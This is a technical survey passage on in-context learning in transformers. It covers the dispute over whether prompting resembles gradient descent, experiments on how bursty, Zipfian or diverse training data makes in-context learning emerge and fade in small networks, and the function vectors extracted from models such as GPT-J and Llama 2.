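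Suppose that the zero-shot output is $z$, and that prompting and fine-tuning add random vectors $r$ and $r'$, at right angles to $z$ and to each other. Let each have a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$, so both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the changes point in the directions $r-z$ and $r'-z$. Both contain $-z$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14$$

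This is higher than either average in the original experiment, even though the added vectors are unrelated. Without the scaling, the average cosine for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also compared the changes in attention scores, whereas the original measure compared the scores themselves. Those scores may be similar simply because both procedures start from the same model.

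They then applied both corrected measures to models that cannot learn in context. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained token embeddings and normalization but was otherwise random. The table gives averages over the five datasets in this test.

| Measure | Trained | Partly random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

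For attention outputs, the trained model scored no higher than the random ones, so this similarity cannot be evidence of a learning procedure acquired in pretraining. It may come from the network's design or from both procedures using the same examples.

The result for attention scores is more favorable to Dai and colleagues. The trained model did better on average, mostly because of two datasets, but did slightly worse than the fully random model on two others. Deutch and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports what they call the strong correspondence, in which prompting imitates fine-tuning of the whole transformer. They add that they assumed gradient descent in every layer, so their measures would miss a mechanism confined to a few layers.

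### Information from later layers

Fine-tuning also uses information that is unavailable during a forward pass, the ordinary run of a model from input to output. When a model processes a prompt, its tenth layer can use only what the first nine have computed. In fine-tuning, gradient descent compares the final output with the right answer and works backward, so the change to the tenth layer's weights depends on every layer after it.

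Deutch and colleagues therefore propose a variant called layer-causal gradient descent. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates that layer's weights to improve only that prediction. The average cosine similarity with prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, but remained low. The variant also made larger updates, which may have contributed to the improvement, and its updates had little in common with those of ordinary gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues present it only as a possible repair of the hypothesis.

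They also point out that "gradient descent" means different things in the two lines of research. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, attention performs a gradient step on a small linear function, whose gradient is a simple sum over the examples. Dai and colleagues compare prompting with gradient descent on the transformer itself, whose gradient is far more complicated. A network could do the first without doing anything like the second, so evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other.

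### Training on the task to be tested

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some set of weights makes a transformer learn a given task by gradient descent. The second is that pretraining on ordinary text produces weights that do this for any well-defined task. The regression experiments support the first hypothesis but provide little evidence about the second, because their networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on. Shen and colleagues concede that "any well-defined task" may be too strong, and that the second hypothesis might hold only for certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations.

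They also compared the weights von Oswald and colleagues had constructed with those of LLaMA-7B. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMA's matrices had far fewer zeros, even counting weights close to zero. This is weak evidence against the gradient-descent account, because a network can store the same information in rotated coordinates, where most of the zeros disappear.

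The construction also divides its step by the number of examples, which is built into the weights. Shen and colleagues ask how a language model could have the right value when the number of demonstrations varies between prompts. This is a fair objection to the linear version, but softmax attention already averages over positions, so it may not need a separate division.

Their more direct test compared prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four classification datasets, with one to eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, which the earlier theories suggested might contain a smaller model. They compared the ten most probable next tokens after each procedure. Prompting and fine-tuning had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompts that gave the same demonstrations in different orders.

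Fine-tuning also needed more data than prompting. With eight examples, it reached 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on movie reviews. With 512 examples, it reached 69% and 75%, comparable to prompting with a few examples. Like Pan and colleagues before them, Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognize the task and draw on what it already knows. They offer no mechanism of their own and call for experiments on models trained on natural text. They also note that instructions such as "Think step by step" can improve answers without any demonstrations, which gradient descent on examples would not explain.

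These results are stronger evidence against some versions of the claim than others. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, which makes overfitting more likely, whereas Dai and colleagues used one pass. Prompting could differ from long fine-tuning and still resemble a single gradient-descent step. A hidden model that learns from the prompt might also be spread over many layers, which Shen and colleagues could not search exhaustively.

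### Whether order rules it out

Shen and colleagues' strongest theoretical argument is that in-context learning cannot be equivalent to ordinary gradient descent because it is sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. Reordering them can change few-shot accuracy a great deal. If in-context learning were equivalent to some learning algorithm, reordering the demonstrations would change the output of both by the same amount. But ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't affect its output.

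Deutch and colleagues reply that taking the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, avoids the problem. Order then matters, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Shen and colleagues had anticipated this reply and given LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders to measure how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied considerably more with prompting than with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common methods whose results can depend on order.

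The proof thus excludes only gradient descent on all the examples at once. The experiment makes the sequential versions less likely but does not exclude them, because the effect of order also depends on step size. Very small steps barely change the weights between examples, so the order hardly matters.

### A prompt as a change to one layer's weights

Researchers kept looking for a connection between in-context learning and gradient descent after this criticism. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) called the role of gradient descent in pretrained transformers a topic of debate, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists it among the theoretical perspectives on in-context learning. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues derived an equivalence that doesn't require linear attention or a prompt made of examples.

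They consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward block, which begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output without the demonstrations, and $a+\delta$ the output with them. The block then computes $W(a+\delta)$. One can get the same result without the demonstrations by adding to $W$ the matrix

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

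because $\Delta W\,a=W\delta$. This matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is also the smallest change to $W$ that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

With single numbers, suppose the attention output is 2 without the demonstrations and 3 with them, and the weight is 4. With the demonstrations, the block computes 4 × 3 = 12. Removing them and raising the weight to 6 gives the same result, 6 × 2 = 12.

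Because of the residual stream, the equivalence in a full transformer also requires adding a vector in every layer. Dherin and colleagues checked this version on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and the outputs of the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) later extended the theorem.

The equivalent weight changes as more of the prompt is included. Dherin and colleagues show that each change can be written as a gradient step, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of changes. In the example, the weight rises from 4 to 6, which is one step of size 1 down the gradient of the "loss" −2$W$. If it had fallen to 1 instead, that would have been a step of size 1 down the gradient of the loss 3$W$. One can always choose such a loss after seeing the change, so describing the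 change as gradient descent doesn't help predict it.

### From equivalence to mechanism

The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training, as long as $a$ is not zero. It also holds for recurrent networks. Because it holds exactly whether a model learns nothing from its prompt or a great deal, it cannot explain the difference between such models. Dherin and colleagues state that the network never computes the weight change, and that they are claiming the outputs are equivalent rather than describing the circuit.

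The weight change also depends on the query, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same new weights for every query. If the attention output for another query were 5 without the demonstrations and 6 with them, the weight would have to rise from 4 to 4.8 instead of 6. Dherin and colleagues tried to find a single change that works for all queries by fitting one to as many as 100 of them. In a one-layer regression network, the fitted change became a good approximation for new queries as well. If this also worked in a language model, it would show that the model extracts something reusable from its demonstrations, but not that it does so by gradient descent.

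To show that an optimizer is at work, researchers would have to state in advance what error the network reduces. Dherin and colleagues did this for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where their update becomes one gradient step on the squared error, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Dherin and colleagues also compared the updates in a trained regression transformer with those from fine-tuning. The two sets of updates pointed in similar directions and lowered the error in similar ways. This is better evidence than the algebra, because the fine-tuning objective was fixed beforehand. But it comes from a network trained on regression, and the results of Deutch and colleagues suggest that such comparisons need an untrained network as a baseline.

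Researchers could test whether the supposed error signals in a language model behave like errors. If they do, a demonstration that the model already predicts correctly should contribute little, and a surprising one should contribute more. Researchers could then alter the signal for one demonstration and check whether the answer to a new question changes as it would under a gradient step. They could also replace the attention heads involved with ones built to carry out such steps, and see whether the model keeps its few-shot accuracy. They would also need to rule out other algorithms, such as ridge regression and Newton's method.

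Tests of behavior alone are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues took LLaMA 2's failure on altered inputs as evidence against a general learning algorithm, but they note that nobody knows beforehand which algorithm a language model would have learned. If the model performs gradient descent on features such as a sentence's sentiment, scrambling the input would destroy those features and leave the algorithm nothing useful to learn from.

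## Training data that makes in-context learning appear and fade

The gradient-descent account concerns how a trained network uses its demonstrations. It doesn't explain why training produces this ability, when a network could also lower its loss by storing more answers in its weights. To study this, several groups contrast in-context learning with *in-weights learning*, in which a model uses information stored in its weights during training, without help from the prompt. They train small networks on data that both kinds of learning can predict, then test them on prompts where only one kind gives the right answer.

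### Characters with fixed labels

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) built such a test from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network must predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training.

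In a "bursty" sequence, the character in the ninth image appears three times among the first eight. The network can find a matching image and copy its label, or recall the label from its weights. A second character also appears three times, so always choosing the most common label doesn't work. In the other sequences, all the characters are chosen at random. The ninth character rarely appears among the first eight images, so the network has to recall its label.

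The test of in-context learning uses two characters that the network has never seen, with four examples of each. One gets the label 0 and the other the label 1, at random for each sequence, so the correct answer can come only from the context. The researchers compare the network's scores for only these two labels, so guessing is right half the time. The test of in-weights learning uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but the context doesn't include the character the network has to label. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries.

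### Bursts, rare classes and skewed frequencies

Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on many versions of this data. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, as did raising it further to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images.

With more characters, each one appears less often, so the network has fewer chances to memorize its label. This is only part of the reason, because in-weights learning was much slower with 1,600 characters than with fewer, even after the same number of exposures to each character.

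Two other changes favored in-context learning. In one, each character had several possible labels but kept the same one within a sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text. In the other, the images of a character varied more. The second result surprised Chan and colleagues because variation makes a character harder to recognize by either memorization or matching. The variation apparently hindered memorization more.

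In all these experiments, one kind of learning gained at the expense of the other, whereas large language models clearly do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the character with frequency rank $x$ is

$$p(x)\propto\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, all characters are equally common. If $\alpha$ is 1 and there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data. If $\alpha$ is 3, the three most common make up 97%.

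When character frequencies in the training data followed a Zipfian distribution with exponent $\alpha=1$, the transformer memorized the labels of the ten most common characters but not the rare ones, and still learned new characters from the context. With no skew it learned only from the context, and with a stronger skew it lost the ability to learn from the context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best exponent may differ in other training set-ups.

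They also present their results as evidence against the view that language models only draw on examples from their training, because the transformer did almost as well on new characters as on familiar ones. The test supports a limited version of this claim, since only the characters and their pairing with labels were new. The transformer had already seen the labels 0 and 1 in training, where bursty sequences had rewarded the same procedure of finding a match and copying its label.

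### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network or an LSTM of the same depth, layer size and number of parameters. They tried many training settings, but neither network did better than guessing on the in-context test. The recurrent networks were also worse than the transformer at in-weights learning, so a stronger tendency to memorize cannot explain the failure. Chan and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that a recurrent network has to keep all eight images and labels in its activations until the ninth image arrives, whereas an attention head can access each one directly.

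Attention is not necessary for in-context learning in general. Younger and colleagues' LSTM learned new functions with fixed weights in 2001, and the LSTM that Xie and colleagues trained on invented documents used demonstrations better than their transformers did. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) cites a paper from the same year on in-context learning without attention in chemical reaction networks, which are not neural networks in the usual sense. The recurrent networks' failure therefore can't be generalized beyond this task and this way of training.

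### Why the ability appears suddenly

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the effects of the training data in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers and a classifier on top. Reddy used random vectors with a little noise instead of images. Each sequence had eight item-label pairs, and there were 32 labels in all.

Reddy suggests that memorization and in-context learning compete. The network acquires each at its own speed, and whichever it acquires first removes most of the loss, leaving little gradient for learning the other. More classes slow down memorization, and more copies of an item in the context speed up in-context learning. A Zipfian distribution allows both because the network memorizes the common classes early, while the many rare ones still contribute enough loss for it to learn in context.

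In-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. Before the jump, attention showed no clear pattern. Afterwards, the two layers formed an induction head. To explain the jump, Reddy reduced the network to three adjustable numbers, written here as $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. With $N$ pairs in the context,

$$s=\frac{e^{b_1}}{e^{b_1}+N},\qquad y=b_2\,s,\qquad z=b_3\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}$$

Here $s$ is the share of a label's attention that goes to the item before it, and $y$ is the matching score between the final item and the correct label. The result, $z$, is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context.

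Each formula uses the result of the one before it, so a change in one number may have no effect until another has grown. With eight pairs and $b_2=0$, $z$ is zero whatever $b_1$ is. With $b_2=6$, raising $b_1$ from 0 to 5 increases $z$ from about $0.05\,b_3$ to $0.95\,b_3$. As long as $b_3$ is zero, changing $b_1$ or $b_2$ has no effect.

Training can still raise $b_3$ from zero because guessing at random among the labels in the sequence helps a little. Each sequence contains only eight of the 32 labels, so this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. As $b_3$ slowly increases, the gradients for $b_2$ and $b_1$ grow, and then all three numbers reinforce one another and the loss drops abruptly. This fits the order that Muşat and colleagues later proved for a similar task, in which the circuit forms from the output backward.

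If this explanation is right, training should become unreliable when the crude strategy has no value. Reddy tested this with eight labels, all present in every sequence. Only two of six training runs reached the in-context solution, and the other four ended in a worse one. The full network did not learn it reliably either. This is good evidence that an easier skill can help a network learn a harder one. Reddy speculates that a series of such steps might explain sudden improvements in large language models but did not test this.

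### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy rose to a peak and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline in in-context learning.

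This was surprising because no training sequence required memorized labels; copying from the context was enough to get every answer right. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorization may replace copying because attention never puts all its weight on the matching example. A network that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 makes no errors but still has a loss of about 0.05 nats, so training continues to favor any method that gives the correct label a higher probability.

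They varied the network and the data to see what affects the decline:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect, and a lower peak with 18 layers than with 12 |
| Longer vectors | Higher peak and slower decline |
| More characters | Higher peak and slower decline |
| More images per character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
| Zipfian frequencies, $\alpha=1$ | Later peak and slow decline |
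| Zipfian frequencies, $\alpha=2$ | In-context learning never appears |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline during the experiment, but little or no in-weights learning |

The effect of longer vectors suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, but longer vectors could also simply make the network better at in-context learning. To check, the researchers trained networks on data where only one of the two strategies would work. Longer vectors consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so the slower decline on the mixed data probably came from reduced competition. Penalizing large weights only in the attention layers did not prevent the decline, but penalizing them in the feed-forward blocks or the part that processes images reduced it. Earlier research had linked feed-forward blocks to stored knowledge, so this result also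 fits the idea that in-context learning competes with memorization.

### Competition and cooperation

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that takes over is not purely in-weights learning. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks on sequences of only two image-label pairs and a final image. One of the pairs always showed the same character as the final image. Suppose that in training, character X has the label 24 and character Y the label 25. When X is the final image, the tests look like this:

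| Context | Answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| X labeled 0, Y labeled 1 | 0 | In-context learning |
| Two other characters with their own labels | 24 | In-weights learning |
| Two other characters, one of them labeled 24 | 24 | A stored association, with the label available in the context |
| X labeled 25, Y labeled 24 | 25 or 24 | 25 if the network follows the context, 24 if it follows its training |

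By the end of training, the network did almost perfectly on the third test but barely beat guessing on the second. It had learned which label belongs to which character but could use this only to choose among the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this "context-constrained in-weights learning". On the fourth test, the network followed the context at first and its training later, with a long period in between when both strategies were present.

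A network with the hybrid strategy fails both of the original tests, in-context learning with new labels and in-weights learning without a useful context, so those tests would make it look as if it had learned very little.

Before the change, the network has an induction circuit. Afterward, its first-layer heads attend to their own position instead of the previous one, while the second layer still copies labels. The researchers checked this by combining layers from different points in training. When they paired the final second layer with earlier versions of the first, the network behaved as it had at those earlier points, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at some point and let the rest change, the network's behavior stayed nearly the same.

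The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second, and this sharing helps in-context learning get started. When the researchers shuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a network trained from scratch learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from the original network. In-context learning appeared more easily when it was not the only way to solve the task.

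That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once learned in context, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid task. These also worked, but only if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer appeared, even when the researchers switched to data that allowed it.

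They summarize these relations in a small mathematical model, in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=(E_{\text{context}}+\mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}}+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^{2}$$

$E_{\text{context}}$ is the error of in-context learning, and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ is the error of the hybrid strategy. Both depend on the vectors $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. $E_{\text{context}}$ also depends on $a$, and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ on $d$. The last term represents the competition for the first layer. It multiplies every entry of $a$ by every entry of $d$, so it is zero only if $a$ or $d$ is zero. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, so in-context learning develops faster. But with $\mu$ above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss all the way down, and it eventually replaces in-context learning.

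If $\mu$ is zero, either strategy can remove the loss completely, and the faster one should stay. To reproduce this in the transformer, the researchers put an exact copy of the final image in the context, instead of a different image of the same character. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward blocks, though fading is much slower in that network and was still incomplete when training on the ordinary data ended. The experiment supports the earlier suggestion that imperfect matches cause the decline. It is also the best evidence for the small model, which otherwise mainly fits curves it was designed to fit.

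It may also explain why Reddy saw no fading. Reddy suggested that only larger networks slowly memorize their training data, but in-context learning also faded in the two-layer transformer that Singh and colleagues used in 2025. In Reddy's data, two items of the same class were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so matching them left little error for memorization to remove.

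### How many tasks a network needs to see

The fading experiments used item-label pairs, but the same contrast appears in regression, where one can calculate what a memorizing network and a generalizing network should each predict. Garg and colleagues had trained their network on a new linear function for every prompt, so it could not memorize them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed set of $M$ functions before training and trained the network only on those. Each function had eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples.

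They compared the transformer with two reference predictors. One assumes that the function is among the $M$ seen in training, and the other that its coefficients come from the same normal distribution as those functions but could have any values:

$$\hat w_{\text{seen}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-S_i/2\sigma^{2}}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-S_i/2\sigma^{2}}},\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{T}X+\sigma^{2}I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

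Here $w^{(i)}$ are the coefficients of the $i$th training function, $S_i$ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which was 0.25. The predictor for seen functions averages over them and gives the most weight to those that fit the examples best. It makes the smallest possible error on the training functions. The other predictor, ridge regression, is the best for new functions.

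Suppose there is only one coefficient and the training functions had slopes of 1 and 3. The prompt comes from a new function with a slope of −1 and contains the example (1, −1). The squared errors of the two training functions are 4 and 16, so nearly all the weight goes to the slope of 1, and more examples strengthen this wrong answer. Ridge regression gives a slope of −1/1.25, or −0.8, after one example and −0.94 after four such examples.

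With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer performed like the first predictor, doing very well on functions it had seen and poorly on new ones. As the number of functions grew, the transformer's performance moved toward that of ridge regression much faster than the first predictor's did.

Raventós and colleagues find a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, which they define by the effect of further training on the same functions. More training makes the network's predictions more like those of the first predictor below the threshold, and more like those of ridge regression above it. Good performance on new functions therefore begins to develop well below the threshold, but there it tends to disappear with more training, much like the in-context learning of characters. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions.

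Above the threshold, the network does not reach the lowest possible training loss, since the first predictor would still do better on the training functions. This is a problem for the theory that a prompt only selects among tasks from training. A perfect Bayesian predictor for this training data would act like the first predictor, however many functions the data included. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior includes functions the network never saw.

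To test whether the network simply remembered the functions imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred each remembered function by the amount that gave the best results on new ones. The transformer still did better. They also trained the small transformer for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. This makes it less likely that networks above the threshold just needed more time to memorize, but no finite experiment can rule that out.

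The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled when the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32. A penalty on large weights lowered it. Making the small transformer deeper or its vectors longer raised it, so a network with more capacity may need more varied training to generalize.

Theory gives a very different figure for a simpler network. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) finds that generalization begins to improve sharply once there are about as many training functions as coefficients, which would be eight for this problem. The figures differ partly because they mark different points in the transition, and probably also because the simpler network has much less room to store individual functions. Other kinds of diversity matter besides the number of functions. *When can in-context learning generalize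 out of task distribution?* studies one of them and also finds a transition from a specialized solution to a general one.

### Fit and complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked whether one principle could predict both the threshold and the fading. They trained transformers on regression, classification and the simpler problem of predicting the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. For each, they defined a memorizing predictor, based only on the tasks seen in training, and a generalizing predictor, based on every task the training set could have contained. The networks almost always behaved like one of these predictors or a mixture of the two.

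In their theory, the network's answer is an average of these two predictors' answers, weighted by how probable each has become during training. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage counts for more as training goes on. Its disadvantage is its complexity, since it has to store every task.

Suppose that a memorizing predictor's loss is 0.001 nats lower per prediction than a generalizing predictor's, but that its additional complexity carries a penalty of 5,000 nats. The two predictors are then equally probable after 5 million predictions, when the network shifts from mostly generalizing to mostly memorizing. If the number of tasks doubles, the penalty also roughly doubles, to 10,000 nats. The benefit of memorizing shrinks, because a larger set of tasks covers more of the possibilities. If that benefit falls by half, the shift comes after 20 million predictions,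 four times as many as before. With enough tasks, it would come too late to observe. This sketch leaves out Wurgaft and colleagues' assumption that loss falls as a power law with the amount of data, but it shows why they expected the time until memorization to grow faster than the number of tasks, a prediction their experiments confirmed.

After its three constants were fitted, the theory predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights, even under conditions not used in the fitting. This is much stronger evidence than explaining a single curve would be. However, the theory requires knowing both predictors in advance, which is possible only when the researchers have designed the tasks. It also does not specify how gradient descent comes to weigh fit against complexity, or which circuits implement the two predictors.

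### Four strategies in one kind of network

Gibson and colleagues looked for those circuits in a two-layer transformer with feed-forward blocks. Its training sequences came from $K$ Markov chains, each of which has ten states and fixed probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The network had to predict the next state. It used four strategies:

| | Uses single states | Uses pairs of neighboring states |
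|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predicts states according to how often they have occurred in the sequence | Predicts states according to how often they have followed the current one |
| Memorizing | Identifies the chain by how often its states occur, then recalls its probabilities | Identifies the chain by its transitions, then recalls its probabilities |

All the networks began with the simplest strategy, generalizing from single states. With few chains, they then memorized, first using single states and then gradually using pairs. With many chains, they switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs. With an intermediate number, they generalized from pairs for a while and then memorized.

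To trace the circuits, the researchers replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. Networks that generalized from pairs used an induction head that averages over everything that has followed the current state. Networks that memorized from pairs used a circuit that encodes pairs of neighboring states and combines them over the whole sequence into a vector representing the chain. This vector controls how later parts of the network respond to the current state. Both circuits adapt to the prompt with fixed weights, so observing this adaptation would not show which circuit a network has.

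Researchers had disagreed about why more varied data leads to generalization. One hypothesis was that a network runs out of room to memorize. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* instead attributed the transition to the relative speeds of learning. Gibson and colleagues find a role for both, at two different thresholds in the number of chains. Above the lower threshold, the generalizing circuit forms before the memorizing one, which takes longer to form when there are more chains. Above the higher threshold, the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it should keep generalizing indefinitely.

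Between the thresholds, generalization is temporary, and the researchers interpret its loss as a form of overfitting. Its duration grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the number of chains and the higher threshold, so halving that distance makes generalization last about four times as long. The researchers partly extrapolate the existence of the higher threshold from this pattern, because no experiment can run forever.

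### How far this applies to language models

None of these groups pretrained a language model on deliberately altered text. Singh and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA models. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five tokens each and gave each class a label. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it later faded, and sooner than with images. Fading therefore does not depend on images, but the sequences were still lists of items and labels rather than sentences.

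Ordinary text has the properties that favored in-context learning in the small networks: rare words come in clusters, many words have several meanings, and word frequencies are strongly skewed. It is therefore plausible that these properties also matter in language models, but text differs from lists of labeled characters in many other ways that could matter more. It is also hard to say how many tasks a body of text contains, as Raventós and colleagues point out, so nobody can yet check whether a language model's training data is above or below a threshold like theirs.

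In-context learning shows no clear sign of fading in large models. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score stayed about constant after its early rise. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large vocabulary and skewed frequencies of text might only delay the decline. Another possible reason is that text keeps introducing new names, numbers and plots. The network in the character experiments could eventually memorize every answer it needed in training, but a language model can't learn the name of a new document's main character by training on old documents.

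Wang, Tang and colleagues had found a similar competition in language models, between task recognition and task learning during pretraining.

The results from small networks are also a reason for caution about attributing in-context learning to size. Pan and colleagues and Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger language models learn more from the labels in a prompt. But whether Chan and colleagues' transformer learned in context depended on its training data, and Singh and colleagues' transformer lost the ability with more training and no change in size. This is a further reason to trust comparisons within one model family, such as PaLM, more than comparisons between families.

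A more direct test would be to pretrain two language models of the same size, one on ordinary documents and one on the same text cut into passages and shuffled, so that rare words no longer cluster. At several points in training, researchers could test how well each model learns invented words and labels from its prompt. If burstiness matters for language as it did for handwritten characters, the model trained on shuffled passages should learn fewer of them.

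## Function vectors and induction heads compared

If a prompt contains the pairs "big → small" and "early → late" and ends with "hot →", the model should answer "cold". An induction head cannot copy this answer because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In 2023, two groups found that pretrained language models form a vector that represents the task when they process such prompts. When the researchers inserted this vector into a run whose prompt had no demonstrations, the model often performed the task.

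### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues first ran GPT-J on many prompts with demonstrations of opposites, recorded the vector at the last token after layer 12, and averaged these vectors. They then gave the model new words without demonstrations and added the average at the same layer. GPT-J produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time.

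This average mixes the output of every attention head and feed-forward block up to layer 12. To find the heads that carry the task, they tested each head separately:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct opposites and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that a prompt might contain "big → late" and "early → small". The model now gives "cold" a lower probability after "hot".
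3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from the first step, and record how much the probability of "cold" rises.

In symbols, the effect of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with the right answer $y$ is

$$\text{effect}(a)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

where $\bar a$ is the head's average output. If the replacement raises the probability of "cold" from 0.05 to 0.12, the effect is 0.07. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over many prompts and tasks, which favors heads that help with tasks in general. In GPT-J, they kept the top 10 of 448 heads. At the end of a prompt, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations.

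The function vector for opposites is the sum of the ten heads' average outputs on prompts about opposites. Other tasks use the same heads, but their average outputs differ. When the vector for opposites was added to prompts without demonstrations, GPT-J gave the right answer 48.2% of the time. The test used only words whose opposites GPT-J had found with ten demonstrations, so the vector reproduced about half of what the demonstrations achieved.

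The table shows average accuracies on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled answers | Same, with vector | No demonstrations | Same, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

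The function vector works better with shuffled demonstrations, which still show the format and the kind of answer, than with no demonstrations. On 34 additional tasks without demonstrations, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

The vector was taken from prompts in a list format, but it also works in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the test word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

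Function vectors seem to do more than make suitable words more probable. When Todd and colleagues converted them directly into token probabilities, the one for past tenses favored past-tense verbs, and the one for opposites favored words such as "negate" and "wrong". But a new vector built to match the probabilities of the top 100 tokens for opposites achieved an accuracy of only 4.8%. Function vectors also had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to carry out a procedure that the vector triggers. This fits the theory that a prompt selects a task the model has already learned, at least for tasks like these, which a language model can learn in pretraining.

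### Replacing the whole vector

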